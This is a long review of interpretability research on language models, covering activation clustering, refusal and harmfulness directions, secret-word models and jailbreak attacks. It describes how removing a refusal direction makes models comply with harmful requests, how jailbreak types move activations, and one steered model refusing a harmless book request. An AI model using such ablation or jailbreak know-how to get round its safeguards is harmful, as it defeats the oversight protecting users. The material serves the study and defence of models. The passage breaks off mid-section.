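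A tiny probability does not guarantee a useful handle. With a base rate of 50%, 1,100 refusals among 2,000 members is also about a 4 in a million result, but treating every member as a refusal would be wrong 45% of the time. The cluster with 27 refusals is 90% refusals, but it could still miss most of the refusals in the whole set. If all 160 clusters had 30 members, the set would contain about 2,400 refusals, and this cluster would hold only about 1% of them.

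Tyagi's main worry about clustering is that a region may capture only part of a concept. One region might capture happiness together with sunshine, and another happiness together with tasty food. Both would distinguish happy text from sad text, but neither would cover happiness as a whole. Rumbelow replies that the model may have two representations of happiness, in which case a method designed to find only one would reflect our expectations rather than the model.

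The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the cluster's members are independent. Thirty rewordings of one request, or thirty tokens from one prompt, are closer to one observation than to thirty.

### Shuffled labels and held-out prompts

A shuffled-label control estimates, without a formula, how well the best cluster would score by chance. The researcher keeps the clusters fixed, randomly reassigns the refusal labels among the prompts, and records the highest score of any cluster. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of top scores to expect when the labels are unrelated to the clusters. If the top score with the real labels beats 990 of the 1,000 shuffled scores, a result this good would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

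The score has to account for cluster size, as the coin-toss probability does. The plain share of refusals won't work, because some small cluster will reach 100% in almost every shuffle. If the prompts include families of rewordings that share a label, the shuffle should also keep each family together. Otherwise the control will underestimate how well a cluster can match a behaviour by chance.

A researcher can also check the match on held-out prompts by choosing a cluster using one set of prompts, assigning a new set to the existing clusters, and measuring the refusal rate again. If the ten pure clusters of four arose only by chance, the model would refuse about half of the new prompts assigned to them.

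The new prompts should also differ from the old ones in the ways that future prompts will. In Rumbelow's first refusal experiment, the 50 held-out prompts came from the same two collections of harmful requests as the prompts used for clustering. Testing on them can reveal a region that matched the clustering prompts by chance, but not one that captures the style of those collections.

### Do the members have anything in common?

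An actual-versus-decoy test checks whether a cluster is coherent before anyone gives it a name. The version for the Qwen dictionary, with its tree of 64 to 2,048 clusters, works as follows:

1. Choose a cluster and take the 20 snippets of text whose activations match it best. Each snippet has one marked token and up to 25 tokens of context on either side.
2. Make a decoy set by taking one snippet from each of 20 other clusters.
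3. Show both sets to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ask which one comes from a single cluster.

Across 500 trials per setting, the judge was right about 97% of the time for clusters and 79% for SAE features, compared with 50% for guessing. It did nearly as well with 64 clusters as with 2,048, although one might expect broader clusters to be harder to recognise.

The comparison favours the clusters, because each cluster has far more candidate snippets than each SAE feature. With 64 clusters, each has about 161,000 candidates, so the best 20 are roughly the top 0.01%. The SAE has 65,536 features with about 39 candidates each, so the best 20 are about half of them and include many weak matches. Even with 2,048 clusters, each would have about 5,000 candidates. A fairer test would take the same fraction of candidates from both, or draw snippets at random from the whole cluster.

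The test also measures whether the snippets look alike, so a cluster that passes may have nothing to do with behaviour. A cluster that contains only the word "in" would pass easily. To test a refusal cluster, the judge would need to see the model's replies as well as the text before them.

### Choosing a region with labels

On the AxBench concept benchmark, the clusters in the revised version of Rumbelow's paper had a mean AUROC within 0.009 of the probe's. The benchmark's paper, *AxBench* (2025), found no statistically significant difference between its three best methods, all of which fit a direction to labelled examples. The clusters are therefore close to what looks like a shared upper limit for simple labelled methods.

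The clusters' score rose from 0.881 in the first version of the paper to 0.937 in the revised version. The 0.881 score came from the dictionary with 5,796 regions, and the revised paper also lists a finer one, with 18,674 regions built from 11.9 million activations. Both versions use leader clustering on the same layer of the same model, so the improvement probably comes from the finer resolution or from how regions are selected and scored.

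The selection step can make a large difference by itself. On AxBench, the SAE did much better when labelled examples were used to choose the feature for each concept than when the feature was assigned in advance. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report a similar effect when SAE features are used to change a model's output. SAEs had done poorly on AxBench's steering test, but when a supervised procedure selected and labelled the features, they came close to the performance of LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights. The result concerns SAE features, but it suggests that a weak result for clusters could also be due to poor selection.

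Selecting one region from thousands requires enough labelled examples to make chance matches unlikely. With five passages that express a concept and five that do not, a region with random scores would rank all five positives above all five negatives with probability 1/252. Among 5,796 such regions, about 23 would be expected to separate the passages perfectly by chance. With ten passages of each kind, the expected number falls to 0.03.

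AUROC is also a poor guide to how a detector performs when the concept is rare, and *AxBench* points out that most concepts are rare in real text. Suppose a detector catches 90% of positive passages and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If one passage in 100 is positive, out of 1,000 passages it flags 9 correctly and 99 wrongly.

### Finding a secret word

In an experiment with the Taboo models, Rumbelow searched for something that a researcher may not be able to name beforehand. Each of the 21 models was trained to hide a different secret word while giving hints about it. Rumbelow gave each one the same user prompts as the base model and recorded activations at the two fixed tokens that open the assistant's turn, before any hint appeared. Regions containing activations from the fine-tuned model but none from the base model became candidates. Rumbelow then read the candidates with the logit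 lens and, for each model, reported the one that best matched the secret word.

These are six of the 21 results, all from layer 32. A rank of 1 means that the secret was the highest-scoring token.

| Secret | Regions in dictionary | Members of chosen region | Rank of secret | Words from the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moon | 121 | 315 | 1 | moon, lunar |
| cloud | 49 | 5 | 2 | clouds, cloud |
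| chair | 42 | 25 | 4 | furniture, chairs |
| book | 87 | 60 | 19 | books, novels |
| rock | 58 | 5 | 563 | stadiums, CDs |
| salt | 72 | 5 | 3,979 | unrelated |

The secret was among the top four tokens for 17 of the 21 models. For two more, whose secrets were "book" and "song", the region gave related words, bringing the total to 19. Reading a list of tokens leaves room for judgement. Rumbelow counts "rock" as a failure, but a generous reader might connect stadiums and CDs with rock music.

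Rumbelow used the secret to choose which region to report, so here too there were many chances for a coincidental match. Coincidence is still an unlikely explanation for the 17 clear cases. Even the largest dictionary has only 121 regions, so the top four tokens of each region add up to at most 484 of the more than 89,000 in the vocabulary. If these tokens were random, the secret would appear among them less than 1% of the time. This figure is only a rough guide, because common words are probably more likely to appear than rare ones. A better control would search for each secret in the candidate regions of the other 20 models.

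An investigator who didn't know the secret would need another way to choose a region. Rumbelow tried picking the two where the fine-tuned model's activations most outnumbered the base model's. In 13 of 21 models, the secret was among the top four tokens of at least one of the two, so the investigator would have up to eight words to consider. The rule missed "cat", "chair", "cloud" and "blue", though each had a readable region elsewhere in its list.

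Rumbelow also gave words from the top-ranked region to a second model that had to guess the secret. The words improved its guesses for "gold", "smile" and "moon" but made them worse for "chair" and "flag". The words for "chair" were "Sure" and "OK", so the region probably reflected how the fine-tuned model begins its replies. The words for "flag" often led the second model to guess "banner". A region can be new and easy to read without containing what the investigator wants.

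The ranking also depended on the layer. For "gold", the secret ranked first at layers 32 and 36 and third at layer 16, but 20,624th at layer 20 and 89,424th at layer 40.

### Clusters of reasoning sentences

The match between clusters and human categories can also be poor. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) clustered the written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a small grid to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. They averaged the layer-15 activations within each sentence, reduced the results to 100 dimensions, and ran k-means with 12 clusters on 25,000 of about 154,000 sentences. K-means assigns every sentence to a cluster, whether or not it belongs to a natural group. They also tried HDBSCAN, which forms clusters only where points are dense, and it left 77.1% of the sentences unassigned as noise.

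Separately, gpt-oss-20b sorted the sentences into four categories: reading the grid, solving the problem, checking the work, and concluding. Okcu and colleagues compared these labels with the clusters for 20,366 sentences using normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two groupings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The score was 0.131. Twelve clusters can't match four categories exactly, but equal-sized clusters, with three making up each category, would score about 0.7. Labelling errors may explain part of the disagreement. Among 152 sentences that the researchers also labelled by hand, only 32% of those the model marked as checking were actually checking. In their analysis, Okcu and colleagues refer to the clusters by number rather than by name.

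Some clusters were nevertheless related to what the model did. Okcu and colleagues tracked the model's decision by interrupting its reasoning at up to 80 points and making it choose a move. They defined commitment as the point after which this choice no longer changed. Cluster 10 accounted for 14.0% of sentences at commitment, compared with 5.9% at matched positions in the reasoning behind the same decisions. Matching matters because reasoning tends to progress from reading the grid to solving the problem anyway. Simply comparing sentences before and after commitment would have highlighted cluster 11, whose share rose by 12.8 percentage points.

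Okcu and colleagues also looked at sentences where the preferred move changed. Four clusters were 1.33 to 1.65 times as common in those sentences as in a control that shuffled the changes within each decision. All four associations remained significant after a false-discovery correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. But only 4.59% of all sentences contain a change, so the figure is roughly 8% even in the most strongly associated cluster. That cluster would therefore be a poor detector by itself.

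The same data show how easily a cluster can get the wrong name. All four clusters were more common both when the model switched from a good move to a bad one and when it did the reverse. "Changing the decision" is therefore a better description than "error", which someone might have chosen after looking only at the switches from good to bad. Similarly, if a cluster is common in refusals, researchers should check it against harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

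Even a well-chosen name for a cluster describes only a correlation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls clustering a primitive form of explanation because it groups inputs or activations without describing the mechanism that produces the output. Okcu and colleagues found that they could predict the same agent's behaviour from its activations much better than they could control it by editing them, although this part of their study used fitted readouts and directions rather than clusters. The activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens predicted fairly well how settled the model was on a move (rank correlation 0.77). Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as a random direction of equal size. Replacing all 12 tokens' activations with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. Adding one sentence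 that recommended the model's second choice changed its move in at least 62.5% of cases, even when it was already nearly certain. The tests covered only certain layers and types of edit, so other changes to the activations might have had more effect.

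## Do refusals form clusters of their own?

Harmful requests form clusters in at least two instruction-tuned models. The evidence that refusals form their own clusters is weaker, and it depends on the exceptions in which a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

Rumbelow's experiment clustering 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts gave an early hint that refusals form their own clusters. At layer 20 of the base version of Gemma-2-2B, 569 of the 600 last-token activations fell into a single region, and about half of those came from harmful prompts. In the instruction-tuned version, the same prompts formed five regions that clearly separated harmful from harmless. Refusals were concentrated in one region, although the model answered about a quarter of the prompts there.

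The base model did represent harmful content earlier in the prompt. Its region closest in direction to the tuned model's refusal region contained activations from the middle of harmful requests. Rumbelow suggests that instruction tuning moves this existing direction to the point where the reply begins. However, the closest region may not be very close, and most regions of the two models bear little resemblance to each other.

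### Harmful requests before and after tuning

The revised version of Rumbelow's paper makes the comparison on a larger scale, using the later set of 2,352 prompts, half harmful and half ordinary instructions. Rumbelow recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and built one dictionary for each layer of each model, 116 in all. The main measure is coverage, the share of harmful prompts that lie in regions containing no ordinary instructions. The table shows the layer of each tuned model that separated the prompts best.

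| | Gemma-2-2B-it, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Regions | 162 | 161 |
| Wholly harmful regions | 37 | 91 |
| Coverage | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful regions in which the model refused every prompt | 23 | 52 |
| Harmful prompts that the model answered | 34 | 78 |
| Answered harmful prompts in harmful regions | 32 | 75 |

Gemma's harmful regions average about 31 prompts each, and its other regions average fewer than 10. In Llama the averages are about 13 and 17, so Llama splits harmful requests more finely than ordinary ones.

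Coverage depends partly on the number of regions, and the two have a correlation of 0.78 across the 116 layers. If every prompt had its own region, coverage would be 100% whatever the model represented. Rumbelow therefore compared base and tuned layers with similar numbers of regions. Layer 13 of base Gemma has 49 regions and 23% coverage, while layer 8 of tuned Gemma has 57 regions and 54% coverage. In Llama, the base layer has 59 regions and 38% coverage, while the tuned layer has 65 regions and 87% coverage. The small differences in the number of regions are unlikely to explain gaps in coverage this large.

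Coverage also depends on the layer. Between layers 20 and 24 of Gemma, it varies from 76% to 99% with no matching change in the number of regions. The 99% and 100% in the table are the best results for each model, so a researcher who picked a late layer at random could get noticeably lower coverage.

Wording is a more serious alternative explanation. The harmful prompts and the ordinary instructions come from different datasets, so they differ in style and vocabulary as well as in harm. To estimate the effect of vocabulary, Rumbelow ran k-means on counts of words and word pairs, giving less weight to common ones. With 161 clusters, only 27% of harmful prompts landed in clusters that contained only harmful prompts. This baseline is probably too easy to beat. Two short requests for the same thing may share hardly any words, so word counts work poorly for clustering even when a trained classifier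 can use them well, as on AxBench.

The base models are a better control because they process the same text. Their lower coverage shows that vocabulary alone does not produce the separation at the last token, but it doesn't show that tuning taught the models about harm in particular. A tuned model needs information about the request at the last token to begin its reply, whereas a base model has no training in this format. Tuning might therefore sharpen every distinction between requests, including those unrelated to harm.

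A comparison of Gemma with Llama provides some evidence against this. The two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, so Rumbelow matched regions through the prompts they share. Rumbelow used the prompts in each Gemma region to find the corresponding Llama region, then used that region's prompts to find the corresponding Gemma region. A match counted if this led back to the original region. At the layers in the table, 25 of Gemma's 37 harmful regions matched. When Rumbelow randomly re-paired the prompts between the two models, an average of 2.9 regions matched, and the highest count in 2,000 attempts was 11. Harmful regions in the later layers corresponded closely only after instruction tuning. The same comparison over all regions, harmful or not, showed no such increase, so the change seems specific to harmful requests.

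Matching regions need not contain the same prompts. Suppose one Gemma region contains 30 requests about fraud, and the same requests are split across three Llama regions of 12, 10 and 8. Gemma's region could still lead to the Llama region of 12 and back again, which would count as a match. Since Llama has more than twice as many harmful regions as Gemma, many of the 25 matches may be like this. The two models' regions would then correspond on broad types of harmful request but differ in the details.

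The activation at the last prompt token contains information about the type of harm. Clustering could use this information to separate kinds of harmful request, which may be why harmful prompts spread over dozens of regions. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), which proposes a way to preserve refusals when sampling is more random, computes a refusal score from this activation. Its appendix tests whether the activation also distinguishes ten categories of harm. A linear readout trained on 10,583 labelled harmful prompts reached a mean AUROC of 0.937 on 982 new ones, compared with 0.497 after shuffling the labels. The scores ranged from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate speech. These categories are often clear from the wording, so the result shows only that the information is available at the last token.

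### Harmfulness or refusal?

The lower half of the table shows that the harmful regions track harmfulness better than refusal. Gemma refused about 97% of the prompts in these regions and Llama about 94%, but these rates are high mainly because both models refuse nearly all harmful prompts. When a model did answer a harmful prompt, the activation usually stayed in a harmful region (32 of 34 cases for Gemma and 75 of 78 for Llama).

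The answered prompts are also spread widely. Gemma answered at least one prompt in 14 of its 37 harmful regions, and Llama did in 39 of its 91. If the answered prompts had fallen at random into regions of equal size, about 15 of Gemma's regions and 40 of Llama's would contain none. The actual numbers are 23 and 52, so the answered prompts are somewhat concentrated. Unequal region sizes could explain this, since a small region can easily contain none by chance.

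Refusal may be linked to whether Llama groups a harmful prompt with the others. Three of the answered prompts lie outside the harmful regions, so the 100% coverage figure must be rounded. At most five harmful prompts can lie outside, since any more would round the figure down to 99%. Llama therefore answered at least three of these prompts, compared with about 7% of harmful prompts overall. These are too few to establish a pattern, but it is plausible that Llama sometimes answers because it doesn't detect the harm.

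These figures don't measure how well the regions detect new harmful prompts, because Rumbelow labelled the regions using the same 2,352 prompts that formed them. A region that contains only one prompt also counts as wholly harmful if that prompt is harmful. New harmful prompts might land in harmful regions less often, especially if they are of a kind that the five safety benchmarks don't include. "Harmful" here means that a prompt comes from one of those benchmarks. An answered prompt could lie among refused ones because its style is similar rather than because the model represents it as harmful. A good test would use harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

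*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) included requests of this kind in its experiments on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A chat model receives each request inside a template, which adds fixed tokens after the request to signal that the reply comes next. Without these closing tokens, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. This suggested that the decision to refuse might depend partly on what the model computes at the closing tokens.

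They then compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last token of the template. At each position, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it answered. The position of any other activation h between these two averages is

s(h) = cos(h, average of refused harmful) − cos(h, average of answered harmless)

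A positive value means that h is closer to the refused harmful requests. The exceptional cases gave opposite results at the two positions:

| Request | Closer average at the end of the request | Closer average at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, and those at the end of the template by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers. Zhao and colleagues defined each cluster as an average of labelled examples. The experiment therefore shows that refusal influences where activations lie, but not that a method without labels would find a group of refusals.

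The pattern also holds on average and is less reliable for individual requests. Zhao and colleagues turned the score at the end of the request into a classifier by averaging it over all layers. It correctly classified 94% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 answered, but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. For harmless requests that the models refused, the figures were 100% for Llama 2, 79% for Llama 3 and 92% for Qwen2.

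#### Two results at the last token

Rumbelow's results appear to conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues at the last token before the reply. In Rumbelow's dictionaries, answered harmful prompts stay with other harmful prompts, while Zhao and colleagues found them closer to harmless ones. They used different models and prompts, which may explain the difference. Both results could also be true of the same activations, because comparing activations with two averages is a different test from clustering them.

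Suppose each activation has two coordinates, one for topic and one for refusal. Refused requests about hacking are at (3, 1), refused requests about weapons are at (−3, 1), and answered harmless requests are at (0, −1). An answered request about hacking is at (3, −1). The topic coordinates cancel when we average the refused requests, so their average is (0, 1).

| Compared with | Cosine with the answered hacking request |
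|---|---|
| Average of all refused harmful requests | −0.32 |
| Answered harmless requests | 0.32 |
| Refused hacking requests | 0.80 |

Comparison with only the two averages groups the answered hacking request with the harmless ones, while clustering groups it with the refused hacking requests because they share a topic. A researcher could check whether this happens in a real model by applying both methods to the same prompts and layers. If it does, refusal would be a component that clusters share, and looking for it in a single cluster would be a mistake.

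#### Two directions with different effects

Zhao and colleagues also used differences between average activations to compute a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to the activations of harmless requests could make a model refuse, although the harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2.

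Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The two directions clearly have different effects, but it is less certain that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged. "No" also resembles the beginning of a refusal, so the refusal direction may simply make negative answers more likely.

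The harmfulness directions also vary more with the type of harm than the refusal directions do. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89. We would expect this if the model represents different harms differently but refuses them in much the same way.

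### One direction or many?

Much of this research responds to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues subtracted the average last-token activation of harmless instructions from that of harmful ones at each layer. They then chose the direction whose removal best prevented refusals. Removing it at every layer and token made models comply with harmful instructions, while adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model declined to list books about machine learning, saying that doing so would be "unethical and potentially harmful". The finding held in several families of open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

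Arditi and colleagues call their direction the refusal direction for convenience, but note that it may represent "harm" or "danger" instead. They compare average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, so their method cannot separate refusal from harm. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a direction taken from the end of the template mainly represents refusal, though one from another position or layer might mix the two.

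The evidence that refusal has only one dimension is weaker than the evidence that one direction can control it. Arditi and colleagues point out that the direction of greatest variance is enough to separate harmful from harmless activations, and that after a certain layer it is identical to the difference between the two groups' averages. But if half the prompts are harmful, any large difference between the two halves will tend to dominate the variance, and the harmful prompts can still differ from one another in smaller ways along other directions.

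#### Sub-clusters in plots

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in six instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Bloom models with about 0.3 to 3.2 billion parameters. They reduced the dimensions of last-token activations so they could be plotted, using PCA and two nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, which try to keep neighbouring points together. The harmful instructions split into several sub-clusters at layer 11 of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, while in the Bloom models the harmless instructions split into several sub-clusters.

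Hildebrandt and colleagues conclude that refusal is nonlinear and has several dimensions, partly because nonlinear plots separated harmful from harmless instructions more clearly than PCA plots did. On their separation measure, where 0 means complete overlap and −1 very strong separation, the best score for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct was −0.44 with PCA and −0.89 with UMAP. This difference does not show that the boundary is nonlinear, because a PCA plot leaves out most of the dimensions, and a straight boundary in the full space could separate the instructions just as well. t-SNE and UMAP can also exaggerate gaps or break up a continuous group, so their plots are weak evidence of how many clusters exist.

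A further problem is that Hildebrandt and colleagues coloured the points by whether an instruction was harmful, not by whether the model refused it. The sub-clusters could correspond to topics, as Rumbelow's regions may. They are consistent with harmful requests forming several groups, but they provide little evidence about refusal.

#### Other kinds of refusal

All these experiments concern harmful requests, but models also decline for other reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and requests that treat the model as human. For each category, they subtracted the average activation of benign prompts from that of 32 prompts the model should decline. The main results are for Gemma-2-9B-it, with comparisons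 to Llama 3 and an early Qwen model.

The cosines between the 11 directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. When Joad and colleagues clustered the directions, the safety-related ones formed one group, and those for missing information or abilities formed another. They clustered directions derived from labelled prompts, so the result doesn't show that individual refusals group in the same way.

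A cosine of 0.5 is also weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because most of the directions have the same benign average subtracted from them. Suppose a and c are the averages for two kinds of refusal and b is the benign average, and that all three have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Then

cos(a − b, c − b) = (b · b) / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

The cosines alone can't establish that different refusals have a shared component, because two refusal averages with nothing in common would give the same cosine as a typical pair in the study. This comparison assumes that the averages are at right angles, which they are not in a real model, so it doesn't predict the cosine a real model would give.

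The interventions are better evidence for one. Joad and colleagues tested the directions on 200 prompts, half of which the unmodified model refused. Adding any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should decline and at least 93% of the benign ones. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob, but at this strength the model refuses almost everything, which hides differences between the directions. The directions for missing information or abilities took effect more gradually as the strength increased. The wording also differed, with some directions producing moral objections and others expressions of confusion.

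Removing directions gave less uniform results. In Gemma, removing the direction for any one category stopped at most 14% of refusals in a pool drawn from all 11 categories. Removing a single direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 stopped 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. A single direction can therefore account for most refusals if the examples used to find it are varied enough. Joad and colleagues also report that refusals on safety grounds collapsed when they removed the main safety direction, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that removing it stopped only 2% to 14% of refusals in the mixed pool.

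To see what the categories have in common, Joad and colleagues looked for SAE features that were active more often just before refusals than before answers to benign prompts. A small core of features recurred across the categories. Many others, such as those linked to brief expressions of confusion or to legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few. The shared core fits the intervention results, since directions that draw on it would have similar effects on whether the model refuses.

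The core may not represent refusal itself. When a language model described the recurring features, its labels included harmful requests, illicit content and disinformation, which are properties of the prompt. Some features received a label about harm when the examples came from one benchmark and a label about the model's abilities when they came from another. The study compared refused prompts with benign prompts that the model answered, so a feature for harmful content would pass the selection as easily as a feature for refusal. Comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmful prompts would help separate harmful content from refusal.

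Other revisions of the single-direction account also suggest that refusal has more than one component. Joad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wollschläger and others that found several independent directions that can control refusal, and a 2026 study by Zhang and Sun that separated detecting harm from carrying out the refusal. A strong common direction could still exist, but these results make it less likely that it fully describes refusal.

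Clustering would have difficulty recovering a shared core with many specialised features, because it assigns each activation to a single region. If the legal topic affects an activation's position more than the core does, a refusal to give legal advice will be grouped with other legal requests. Rumbelow's dictionaries for harmful and ordinary prompts contain few requests that a model would decline for lack of information or ability. To find out whether these refusals lie near refusals of harmful requests, a researcher would have to include them when building the clusters.

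## Do jailbroken answers leave a recognisable cluster?

A cluster of successful jailbreaks could reflect the wording of the attack, the harmful request beneath it, or the model's turn towards answering. Four kinds of prompt help to tell these apart:

| Prompt | Attack wording | Harmful request | Model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | no | yes | rarely |
| Failed jailbreak | yes | yes | no |
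| Successful jailbreak | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless request in the same wording | yes | no | usually |

A cluster based on a jailbreak's wording would also contain failed jailbreaks and harmless requests with similar wording, and one based on the harmful request would also contain plain requests that the model refuses. Only the model's shift towards answering separates successful jailbreaks from failed ones, so only a cluster based on that shift could be a handle on the jailbroken response. A monitor would still have to detect that the request is harmful, because models also shift towards answering when they get ordinary questions.

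If jailbroken answers form a single cluster, successful attempts should lie close together whatever the attack, and away from failed attempts that used the same attacks. Most studies don't compare successful and failed attempts, so their clusters are hard to interpret.

### Groups by type of attack

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests in four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. At the end of each prompt, in a middle layer, they computed how the jailbreak had moved the activation:

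Δa = a(request with jailbreak) − a(plain request)

Ball and colleagues then used PCA to plot these differences for the most effective attacks. Each type of attack formed its own group. In the two Vicuna models, related types, such as those that dictate the style of the reply or those that use fiction, also lay near each other. This was less clear in the Qwen and MPT models. They identified the groups by looking at the plot, with each point labelled by attack, and did not run a clustering algorithm.

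Wording could explain most of this. Subtracting the plain request removes much of what is specific to that request, and many attacks add the same text every time. This explanation fits GCG less well, because GCG adds a different string to each request and its differences still formed a group. But the strings all look like gibberish, so the group may still reflect the form of the prompt. Ball and colleagues caution that attacks with similar meanings need not work in the same way, and that dissimilar attacks might.

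Failed attacks seem to form clusters too. In *GUARD-SLM*, Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) made t-SNE plots of last-token activations for nine types of attack in three models with about 7 billion parameters. They report identifiable clusters of attacks in every layer. One of the nine, GCG, succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts on these models. If GCG prompts formed a cluster, as the paper's general description implies, it can't have been a cluster of jailbroken answers.

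### A component that attacks share

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery also averaged the activation differences for each type of attack to get a "jailbreak vector". In the version of their paper published in 2026, the average cosine similarity between these vectors was 0.49 to 0.66, depending on the model, so different attacks move activations in partly the same direction.

Some of this similarity may come from the method. Every vector starts from the same plain requests, and subtracting a common average can by itself produce a cosine of 0.5, as with the refusal directions of Joad and colleagues. As a control, Ball and colleagues computed a vector for translating the requests into Italian, which did not jailbreak the models. That vector was much less similar to the others, but translation may move the activation less than a jailbreak does. A vector from failed jailbreaks would be a better control,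 because it would change the prompt just as much.

The interventions provide stronger evidence of a shared component. For each type of attack, Ball and colleagues took 20 successful attempts and subtracted jailbreak vectors from the activations while the model replied. Vectors from one type of attack also stopped other types. The average success rate fell from 100% to below 5% in all four models. Subtracting a random vector of the same length only reduced it to between 57% and 71%.

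Subtracting a jailbreak vector might stop an attack by making the model refuse more in general, rather than by undoing what the attack did. In three of the four models, the jailbreak vectors point partly away from a harmfulness direction, which Ball and colleagues computed from harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them. Subtracting a jailbreak vector in these models therefore adds some of the harmfulness direction, which can make a model refuse harmless questions. Ball and colleagues repeated the test after removing this direction from the vectors, and the table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded.

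| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Harmfulness direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% |

The harmfulness direction accounts for much of the effect in the first three models and almost none in MPT. The remainder still works better than a random vector, so the attacks probably share something else.

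#### Does the model still register the harm?

Effective attacks lowered the cosine similarity between the activation and the harmfulness direction in most of the models. Ball and colleagues interpret this as the model perceiving less harm. But the size of the drop is a poor predictor of whether an attack works. Attacks that ask for a poem caused one of the largest drops, but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. An attack that gives the model an evil persona caused a smaller drop in Qwen and succeeded about 96% of the time.

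The drop may also partly reflect refusal. Ball and colleagues measured it at the marker that ends the user's instruction, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations after the request group by refusal more than by harm. When Ball and colleagues instead based the harmfulness direction on all the tokens of the request, the drops were smaller in every model except MPT. This is consistent with the first measurement mixing harmfulness with refusal. Such mixing would also help explain why Rumbelow found that most answered harmful prompts stay in harmful regions, although those prompts were not jailbreaks.

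### Attacked and refused requests under k-means

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) ran k-means on activations from Llama-2-7b-chat for 200 queries in each of four classes: ordinary questions, paraphrases of them, harmful requests that the model should refuse, and harmful requests with GCG strings added. They used the class labels only to interpret the clusters.

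The ordinary questions and their paraphrases stayed together throughout. The plain and attacked harmful requests shared a cluster at layer 4 but gradually separated, and by layer 31 each group had its own. We would expect this pattern if earlier layers represent what the request is about and later layers represent whether the model will refuse or answer.

The attack strings themselves might also explain the cluster, whether or not the attacks work. The attacked queries contain the same harmful requests as the plain ones, so the two classes share much of their text, but the strings might affect the activation more in later layers. Zhou and colleagues assigned queries to classes by the behaviour they were meant to trigger. Mia and colleagues recorded a GCG success rate of only 0.2% on the same model, although the rate depends on how the strings are produced and how replies are judged. The attack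 cluster represents the strings if failed attacks fall in it, and the outcome if they join the refused requests. The published clustering result doesn't include this comparison.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a different progression across layers in the same model. In PCA plots with 150 prompts per category, successful jailbreaks lay between harmful and harmless requests at layer 5 and among the harmful ones by layer 15. The plots end well before layer 31, so the jailbreaks could still separate from refused requests later. The results for early layers may differ because these attacks opened with harmless-seeming text, whereas Zhou and colleagues added strings to harmful requests. Either way, a jailbreak's position relative to other prompts depends on the layer and the attack, which makes a single cluster harder to define.

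### Is the cluster just a prompt format?

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for signs of jailbreak prompts in eight models. For each layer, they stacked the activations of all prompts into a three-dimensional array and approximated it with 20 patterns:

activation(prompt n, position t, coordinate j) ≈ Σ aᵣ(n) × bᵣ(t) × cᵣ(j), for r = 1 to 20

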